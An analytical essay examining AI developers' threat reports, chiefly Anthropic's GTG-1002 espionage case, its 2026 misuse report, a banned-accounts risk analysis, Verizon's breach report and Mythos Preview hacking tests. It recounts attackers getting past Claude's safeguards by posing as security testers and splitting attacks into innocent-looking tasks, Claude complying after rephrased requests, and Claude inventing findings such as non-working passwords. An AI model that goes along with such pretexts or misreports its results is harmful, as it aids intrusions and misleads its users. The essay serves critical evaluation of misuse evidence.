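The security professionals in Proofpoint's survey could rarely tell whether a criminal had used a model, but an AI developer often can, because its servers store the attacker's conversations with the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used such records in several public reports. A November 2025 report describes a single espionage operation, and critics complained that they could check almost none of it. A September 2026 report covers several dozen cases and gives far more technical detail.

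### The GTG-1002 operation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its activity, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

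The operators had built a program that divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses and sorted stolen data, mostly using standard open-source tools. People picked the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage.

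Anthropic called this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example claiming to have passwords that did not work. Break-ins are therefore harder to count from conversation logs, which will include false claims of success. Anthropic says it confirmed the handful of break-ins it counted, but it named no victims and did not describe how it checked.

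### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic's full report estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work independently, a figure that most people remember as AI's share of the work. Anthropic based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work.

The AI share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the AI share of that stage would be about 96% by time. But Anthropic's blog post of the same title mentions perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign, all of which needed a person, so the AI share of critical decisions would be zero.

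The figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. Suppose they spent 200 hours on it, and the intrusions then took another 100 hours of work, 85 of them by Claude. Claude would have done 85% of the tactical work but only 28% of the total. (These hours are invented, and the human share would shrink as the group reused the framework on more targets.)

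The blog post dropped the qualification and said that the group had used AI "to perform 80-90% of the campaign".

The percentage also does not measure uplift, or how much the model added, because scanners and password crackers did most of the repetitive work in break-ins long before language models existed. Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people comes closer to measuring it. But he did not explain how he reached that number, and Anthropic has not said how many people the group used.

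Only Anthropic could have produced the 80 to 90% figure, because a victim sees scans and login attempts that look much the same whether a person, a script or a model launched them. Outsiders can sometimes infer that a model was involved. According to The Stack, the security vendor Volexity did so in October 2025 for another group with suspected links to China, citing the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive, and its method could not have produced a percentage.

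Even with the logs, Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion about autonomy than some of its evidence supports. It wrote that the speed of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Nobody can type several requests a second, so software must have been sending them. But the speed does not show how many of the choices came from Claude rather than from the framework, which kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

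The blog post also misstated the speed at first, as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. LexisNexis (2025) repeated the original figure. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets.

### The complaints and Anthropic's replies

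Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the 80% ransomware figure, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The Stack quoted another consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The report also did not name the open-source tools.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them to the general public. A company can have good reasons for withholding indicators, such as protecting victims or not alerting the attackers. Klein did not say whether Anthropic withheld them because of the law, an investigation or its own preference. Private sharing lets some outsiders check the claim, but the public learns what they found only if those outsiders report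 it.

Indicators would have helped companies look for the group on their own networks, but they would not have established how much Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack and asked for more direct evidence of Claude's role. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in and which tasks standard tools could have done. Some of this evidence would help other attackers, but Anthropic could show it to an outside examiner without publishing it.

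The report gives no grounds for blaming China, but Klein gave some later. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, because many people in the same time zones keep them and anyone can imitate them. The overlap with known groups would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot see it. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

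Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and wondered whether they had wanted to be caught. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a later advisory that makes the choice look less strange. In it, three American agencies accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of systematically copying American models. If those companies value American models enough to copy them, spies may value them enough to use them despite the monitoring.

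Others saw the report as advertising. The security researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta had released open models itself, so LeCun had an interest in the outcome too. The Stack recalled an earlier exaggeration. In 2024, Anthropic's security chief said a Claude model could find complex software flaws, but an outside researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have invented the flaw in the example.

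Parts of the GTG-1002 report read like a sales pitch. The report justifies continuing to release models that can carry out cyberattacks by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and it notes that Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively on the case. But it also discloses that a simple cover story got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude's output was unreliable, weaknesses a company would be unlikely to invent to impress customers.

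### Later evidence for this kind of attack

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Later evidence has weakened that objection. In May 2026 Sophos found the intruder's workshop described in the previous section without relying on Anthropic's logs, and recovered evidence that Claude and other agents had built and tested attack tools there. Sysdig's JadePuffer case, though exaggerated, is another sign that agents can carry out much of an intrusion.

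These cases make Anthropic's account more plausible, but because they involve different attackers, they cannot confirm who ran GTG-1002, which organisations it breached or whether the 80 to 90% figure was right. Anthropic now uses more cautious language about who ran it. In its September 2026 report, it calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", but does not say whether its confidence has changed.

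### What the September 2026 report selects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns near the start that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Counting each attacking group, case study or copying lab once gives 44 cases:

| Type of misuse | Cases | What outsiders can check |
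|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Some accounts and infrastructure; earlier journalism in one case |
| Influence operations | 9 | Websites, social media accounts, archived posts |
| Rivals copying Claude | 7 | Little beyond Anthropic's own counts |
| Hacking | 6 | Server addresses, names of malware; a Microsoft report in one case |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Little |
| Biological research | 5 | Almost nothing |
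| Scams and fraud | 1 | Web addresses, names of apps |

Anthropic's report on Russia-linked spies was received more warmly. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded it and that, unlike similar reports from OpenAI, it combined in-depth analysis with indicators security teams could use. He also noted that it gave no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects.

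The best-supported hacking case is the one in Martin's headline. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, partly by hijacking hotel Wi-Fi systems. Microsoft, using different data, had already published its own investigation of the hotel attacks in July and linked them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. Microsoft sells security products too, but it had no obvious reason to make Claude look important. Its investigation supports Anthropic's account of the attacks and the attacker, but the account of what Claude did still depends on Anthropic's logs.

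Influence operations are easier for the public to check because they leave published material behind. Anthropic lists fake news sites and links to archived posts, including one from a Russian state outlet that matches Claude's text exactly. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of those involved. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on a public scale of reach and reported that most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement, when it could easily have inflated the threat.

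Anthropic made the biological cases almost impossible to check. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries, specific techniques and most of the biological agents, because the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. This is reasonable, but it means readers must trust the company about research that could be used for medicine or weapons. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

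The same chapter gives one of the report's few denominators. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without that count, readers who saw only five worrying cases could easily have concluded that most such research was worrying.

Anthropic generalises from cases that it describes as untypical. It writes that AI carried out or orchestrated "a majority of the operations described in this report", and lists growing autonomy as a trend. If investigators pick the most novel cases, highly automated attacks will be over-represented, so the majority may reflect how investigators chose cases more than how attackers usually work. The individual cases still show what is possible. One French-speaking hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations, which matters even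 if hardly anyone else could do the same.

CyberScoop quoted both the warning and the majority. It also wrote that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, repeating its mistake of the previous November. Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the operator's plans or reconnaissance.

### Dissidents get ten cases and fraud gets one

Surveillance has more cases than any other category, although older threat reporting would lead one to expect very little about the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic describes people in China using Claude to compile files on Tibetan Buddhists, Catholic cardinals and Uyghur activists, and a consultant in Mali using it to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) focused on these cases.

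The difference probably exists in large part because Anthropic sees the spy's account and does not need the victim as a customer. The use of AI also makes routine work newsworthy. A vendor would have had little reason to write about an official summarising the news by hand, but Anthropic reported on a Chinese operation that used Claude to turn foreign news articles into briefings for officials. Anthropic says the operation displayed no novel capabilities and stood out for its place in the bureaucracy.

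A prominent attacker was one of the three things that used to get a case into a vendor's report, and it still seems to matter. Eight of the ten surveillance cases involve China or Iran. The others are the Malian system and a platform that Anthropic links to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. Vendors' older reports on civil society also focused mainly on a few adversaries of the United States.

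China and Iran do spy on dissidents on a large scale, so eight out of ten could be close to the truth. But Anthropic's rules may also push the number up. The company does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so an official there breaks its terms by logging in, and getting around the block can attract attention. A police force in a permitted country could ask for similar files without attracting that attention.

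The influence operations are more varied. One targeted the Muslim Brotherhood and United Nations investigators, and Anthropic links it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates is one of the seven governments that independent centres had caught attacking civil society but vendors had never named. Anthropic is evidently willing to accuse at least one of America's partners.

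Several surveillance cases also reflect badly on Anthropic. In one Chinese operation, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user rephrased it. In another, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. These admissions make the cases more credible, because Anthropic could have left them out without anyone knowing.

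The report describes only one case of fraud, although fraud costs victims billions of dollars a year. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the prospective partners. In two weeks of April 2026, about 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic acknowledges that the studio used no new technique but stresses the scale. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, had a chapter on fraud with its own case studies, and a separate study of North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities.

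The decline does not show that scammers have lost interest in Claude. A report that selects for novelty will leave out routine romance scams, and fraud is also hard to recognise from a conversation alone. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Some of the difference also comes from how cases are classified, since the hacking chapter includes thieves who sold stolen payment cards and extorted companies.

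### Rivals that copied Claude

Seven of the report's cases concern distillation, a harm that falls largely on Anthropic itself. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. The technique is standard, but Anthropic forbids others to use Claude for it without permission. It accuses seven Chinese AI companies of secretly doing so through fake accounts and resellers, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work.

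A security vendor has good reason to hide a break-in at its own company, but Anthropic has less reason to hide this copying, because the story makes it look like a victim whose models are worth stealing. An especially convenient detail is that researchers at Zhipu supposedly gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and switched to an older Claude and an American competitor's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

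The public also has an interest in these cases. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek did not know that confidential data was going to a third company, and Anthropic argues that a copied model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The American agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, although agencies may rely partly on what developers tell them. Anthropic can count requests from accounts it has linked to Alibaba. It also claims that the answers went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, but that would have happened inside another company, and Anthropic does not explain how it traced them there.

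### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI publishes similar case studies but has recently given more attention to fraud. According to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's February report described accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. It also covered users, probably in China, who looked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings. Claims Journal writes for the insurance industry and may have singled out the fraud cases. Still, OpenAI found fraud on its platform in the same months that Anthropic found little of it to publish. OpenAI has far more consumer users, which could explain some of the difference.

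OpenAI's October 2025 report matched attackers' behaviour to MITRE's standard catalogue of hacking methods, which helps defenders compare it with other cases. The report, as quoted by The Stack, also described some malware that users had built as "low-to-mid maturity", a much less dramatic assessment than Anthropic's a month later. Outsiders can't use either the matching or the description to confirm that a particular attack took place.

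Like Anthropic, Google has reported on attempts to copy its models, in a 2026 threat tracker. It is also better placed than either competitor to check a misuse case, because it runs a large threat intelligence business alongside its AI models. It could in principle match a conversation with the malware later found on a victim's computer. Outsiders would still need to see both the conversation and the malware to verify the match.

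The developers check one another to some extent. Anthropic found a network of fake political posts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Such exchanges, like the reports, are largely voluntary. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, complained that some coverage would blame Claude for the September cases without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered them. He warned that companies will stop making such disclosures if nobody rewards or requires them.

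## What a count of banned accounts can show

A count of several hundred accounts seems a better guide to how attackers usually behave than a selection of novel cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the share of accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein took this as a sign that AI was making attackers more dangerous, but the share could also have risen because Anthropic got better at finding the more serious attackers, even if attackers had not changed.

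### How an account got into the sample

An account was counted only if Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators detected it, the company banned it, and the records contained enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned, but they do not say how many accounts that was in total.

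The sample shows that at least 560 accounts used Claude to write malware, and that at least 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network. These figures count accounts rather than people. Guru and colleagues call each account an "actor", but one person can open several accounts, and several people can share one.

The percentages are less reliable. About 67% of the accounts were used to write malware, but Anthropic probably misses more fraudsters than malware writers, because fraud is harder to recognise in a conversation. The sample also reflects what people use Claude for, since 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

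### Why the score adds its parts

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three ratings:

- *Threat (up to 35 points)* covers how clearly the user intended harm, how skilled the user was, what other intelligence pointed to the user, and how the user tried to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, based on the user's prompts and tools.
- *Vulnerability (up to 35 points)* covers how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the interface lets a user automate it.
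- *Impact (up to 30 points)* covers actual or potential consequences. Anthropic's investigators assess these, along with its classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous activity.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, to find accounts that deserve attention even when one part is absent or unclear. One example is a user who writes working malware but has no known victim. If impact counted as zero, multiplying would make the score zero, and the account would go unnoticed until someone was harmed. Another example is a novice who produces a dangerous exploit by accident, where intent is missing.

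Adding the points for threat, vulnerability and impact makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the total is a poor measure of harm. An account with 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 50. That is above the sample's average of 46.8, even though the user may never have attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

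Scores can also rise even if attackers' behaviour stays the same. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so the same request could have received more vulnerability points in early 2026 than a year earlier. The increase in danger would be real, but the stronger models would have caused it.

### How better detection could produce the whole rise

The publication-odds rule shows how large a change in detection would explain the finding. A share of 33.5% means odds of about 0.50 to 1, and 56.1% means odds of about 1.28 to 1, which is about 2.5 times as high. If accounts of medium or higher risk were at first as likely as low-risk accounts to enter the sample, and later 2.5 times as likely, that would account for the whole rise without any change in attackers.

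The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The same 1,000 malicious accounts exist in each half-year, and the only thing that changes is how many of the riskier ones Anthropic finds and documents.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher risk: accounts that exist | 335 | 335 |
| Medium or higher risk: share entering the sample | 30% | 76% |
| Low risk: accounts that exist | 665 | 665 |
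| Low risk: share entering the sample | 30% | 30% |
| **Medium or higher risk as a share of the sample** | **33.5%** | **56.1%** |

A 2.5-fold change is large for a single improvement in detection, but a 36% advantage for the riskier accounts at each of the three stages (detection, banning and documentation) would produce it. Anthropic's discovery of the GTG-1002 espionage operation in September 2025, partway through the period, also gave it a reason to look harder for serious attackers.

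Better detection could also explain only part of the rise. If the riskier accounts became 1.5 times as likely to enter the sample, the true share would have risen from 33.5% to about 46%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 22.6 percentage points between two groups of roughly 400 accounts.

Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection "may have contributed", but they argue that attackers changed too, because requests for help inside a victim's network became more common. Searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same sample, so if Anthropic caught more of the serious attackers, it would also have recorded more of what they do. The changes are also modest, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

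The analysis also reports a growing number of attackers. Its evidence is a rise in the share of riskier accounts, but that share can rise even if the number of such accounts falls.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary for general readers, leaves out the caveat about detection, though it cautiously calls the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening. Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, makes a stronger claim than either version. The score counts malware that nobody has used, so a higher score doesn't mean that anyone pulled off an attack.

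### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic could separate a change in attackers from a change in detection if it published four further kinds of data:

- *Totals for each stage.* The numbers of accounts it flagged, banned and then left out for lack of detail, by half-year and risk level, would show whether the later stages had started to favour riskier accounts.
- *A comparison with constant detectors.* Anthropic could count only the accounts from the second half that its older detectors would also have caught. If the share still reached 56%, new detectors would not be the explanation.
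- *Scores from a constant grader.* The same versions of Claude and the classifiers would need to score both halves.
- *A check on missed accounts.* Reviewers could examine a random sample of accounts that no detector had flagged. Malicious accounts are rare, so the sample would have to be large, and the review would intrude on innocent users.

Accounts that Anthropic learned about from outsiders would also help, because it did not rely on its own detectors to find them. None of this would show how common attackers are among Claude's users, which would require knowing the number of active accounts.

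A repeat of the study next year would be harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers and is expanding those classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. The next sample should therefore contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers behave as they did before.

### Verizon's calmer reading of the same data

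Two weeks before Anthropic published its analysis, an earlier version of the data appeared in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon is an American telecoms company that also sells security services, and its annual report combines incident records from almost a hundred contributors. The 2025 edition relied on AI platforms' own statements that attackers were using their models, and also reported that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. For the 2026 edition, Verizon could analyse data that Anthropic supplied on 793 accounts.

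The median account had sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few had sought help with 40 or 50. To find out whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods, Verizon counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue used each technique. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

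Verizon also reported that fewer than 1% of the accounts were high or critical risk, so at most seven were. The rise Anthropic announced two weeks later is therefore almost entirely a move from low to medium risk. "Medium or higher" accurately describes the group, but it sounds more alarming than "medium".

The undramatic result has limits. Verizon points out that a completely new technique could not have shown up as one, because Anthropic had sorted all the activity into MITRE's existing categories. A list of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combined them. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues argue that Claude's autonomy made GTG-1002 dangerous, and MITRE's catalogue has no category for autonomy.

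Detection could also affect the scores themselves. According to Verizon's description, Anthropic rates an account partly by its number of "detection hits". If Anthropic's detectors became more sensitive, the same behaviour could trigger more hits and so receive a higher score. Better detection could then raise the share of riskier accounts in two ways, by bringing more of them into the sample and by raising the scores of accounts already there.

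### How 31% of breaches became "AI-related"

Verizon's most widely reported figure was that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. This was the first time that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords. The figure had little to do with Anthropic's data. It includes every breach that began this way, whether or not anyone used AI.

The confusion began with Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which said that 31% of breaches start with software flaws "in an AI world" and that AI was shrinking the time defenders have to respond "from months to mere hours". In the first version of a Reuters story, Shepardson wrote that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials as the top entry point. Another version correctly said that software flaws in general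 had done so, but its headline was still *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*.

Other outlets turned the 31% into a measure of AI use. The full headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* claims that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, is based on Hackread's article and repeats the claim in its title. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* made a similar change. Verizon's own web page for the report changed the median of 15 techniques to "15%".

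AI may have contributed to the rise in exploited flaws, but the report contains other explanations. The typical organisation had nearly 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. Of the known flaws that attackers exploited most persistently, 80% dated from before 2024, so discovering them did not require a new AI model. Verizon had also begun collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which could have changed the mix of breaches in its data.

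Some coverage was more careful. TechTarget reported that attackers mostly used AI to speed up well-known techniques. On the day of publication, Munera (2026) predicted in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that headlines would oversimplify the AI findings. Even Shepardson's first version quoted Verizon's undramatic conclusion a few paragraphs below its mistaken opening.

Verizon's report also contains alarming claims that are not based on the account data. Its review of the year calls VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, "a point of no return for automated threat development". The review also lists PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, without mentioning that it came from a university. In an appendix, the US Secret Service warns of attacks "limited only by the imagination of the algorithms behind them".

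### What a second company adds

Verizon added its own analysis to Anthropic's numbers. It devised the test for unusual techniques, which relies on a public catalogue, and it compared the accounts with its own records of breaches, which Anthropic could not have done from its logs alone. Phishing made up 44% of the ways of getting into a network that attackers had asked Claude about. If AI had made phishing much more effective, more breaches should have begun with it, but its share of breaches barely changed and stood at 16%.

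The comparison is only weak evidence that AI did not help. The number of attacks can grow while their share stays steady, if other kinds of break-in grow too. The two datasets overlap for only eight months because Verizon's incidents end in October 2025. Verizon also notes that its report excludes fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might matter more.

The selection problem remains despite Verizon's involvement, because Anthropic chose the accounts and classified the activity before Verizon analysed it. Verizon could not examine accounts that Anthropic had failed to detect, and it had no equivalent data from OpenAI, Google or people running open models. Verizon cautions that web attacks may have risen in its own records simply because its partners became better at seeing them, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's 56.1%.

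The two companies also have a commercial relationship. Shepardson reported that Verizon belongs to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model for defensive work. Verizon's report thanks Guru and Klein, two of the three people who wrote Anthropic's analysis, as research partners. There is no sign that these ties affected the findings. A company trying to profit from fear would be unlikely to stress that over 97% of the activity involved methods with several known examples, but a reassuring result can also serve an AI developer's interests.

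## Claude Mythos Preview and the outside tests of its hacking ability

Project Glasswing, the programme that Verizon belongs to, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Outside tests have since confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It is less clear that it was much better at finding them.

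### What Anthropic could gain and lose

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Calling the model too dangerous to release also made it sound better than anything competitors were selling, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public. Anthropic planned to sell access to the restricted model too, charging participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to it and $125 per million it produced, once they had used up to $100 million in free credits. Some critics suspected that the model was not ready for general release and that the warning made the delay look responsible.

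The claim also had drawbacks for Anthropic. The company gave up general sales of its best model until June, when it released a successor in two configurations, one of them for general use with safeguards. Calling a product a threat to national security invites governments to restrict it. Fort, the founder of a rival firm, writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that an American directive later suspended access to Mythos for foreign nationals. Engineers at dozens of organisations would soon have noticed if the claim had been false.

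Everyone who assessed the claim had some interest in the answer:

| Assessor | What it stood to gain | What it could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales, investment, a reputation for caution | The model and all its results |
| Glasswing partners | Free credits, early access, new products to sell | The model, on their own software |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evidence that its work matters, continued access to new models | The model, in its own simulations |
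| Epoch AI, a research group | Readers, attention for its index of AI capabilities | Published results |
| Rival firms such as AISLE and Semgrep | Customers who decide they don't need Mythos | Anthropic's published examples, using other models |
| Independent commentators | Readers, a reputation for good judgement | Published documents |

The partners' interests were especially mixed. On the day of the announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised the model on Amazon's cloud service. Security vendors had reason both to fear the model and to praise it. When news of it leaked in March, shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell by about 6%, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Threat Inflation*. Both firms were launch partners in April, which could reassure investors that the model would improve their products instead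 of replacing them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government's science department, is the closest to an independent assessor. It has no products to sell, but it needs developers' agreement to test models that are not on sale.

### Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders could check very little in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical post that accompanied the announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The think tank CSIS nevertheless repeated the claim about every major operating system and browser as fact in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

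For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed since April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This is a good way to let people check a secret claim later, but it proves only that Anthropic had the document in April. It doesn't show how much human help the model received or how many attempts failed.

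Anthropic's estimate of the flaws' severity is weaker. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends reviewers the findings that look most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample, and the remaining reports may contain more mistakes.

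Carlini and colleagues were more careful about cost in the post. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but they warned that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The full thousand runs cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

### The Firefox test and the two bugs

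One of the most quoted results came from a test on the Firefox web browser. Anthropic gave its models flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed in a newer version, and asked them to write working exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, gives the number of attempts as 250, five for each of 50 crashes, so the success rates were 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

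Critics pointed out that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, and that the rate of full success fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed those bugs. They also objected that the test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences.

The notes give a score of 85.2% with the two bugs removed, but that score includes partial successes. It could be consistent with the 4.4% figure, since a model may often get part of the way and rarely finish. However, the 4.4% may be a mix-up, because the notes list the same number as the score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the original test.

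If the 4.4% is correct, the 181 exploits were much less varied than they sound, because the model kept using the same two bugs. Even so, it would have done better without those bugs than Opus 4.6 did with them. The criticism therefore shrinks the advance this test can demonstrate but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic itself disclosed the harder version of the test, when it could have published only the more impressive one.

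### AISI's first tests

AISI tested the model on tasks the institute had built. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network built for practice attacks. Taking over the simulated company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

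The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, included the limit about weak defenses.

A few weeks later, Mythos Preview no longer looked exceptional. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 ties Claude Mythos* reported that the OpenAI model scored 71.4% on expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Sceptics asked why Anthropic had restricted a model that was no better than one OpenAI had released.

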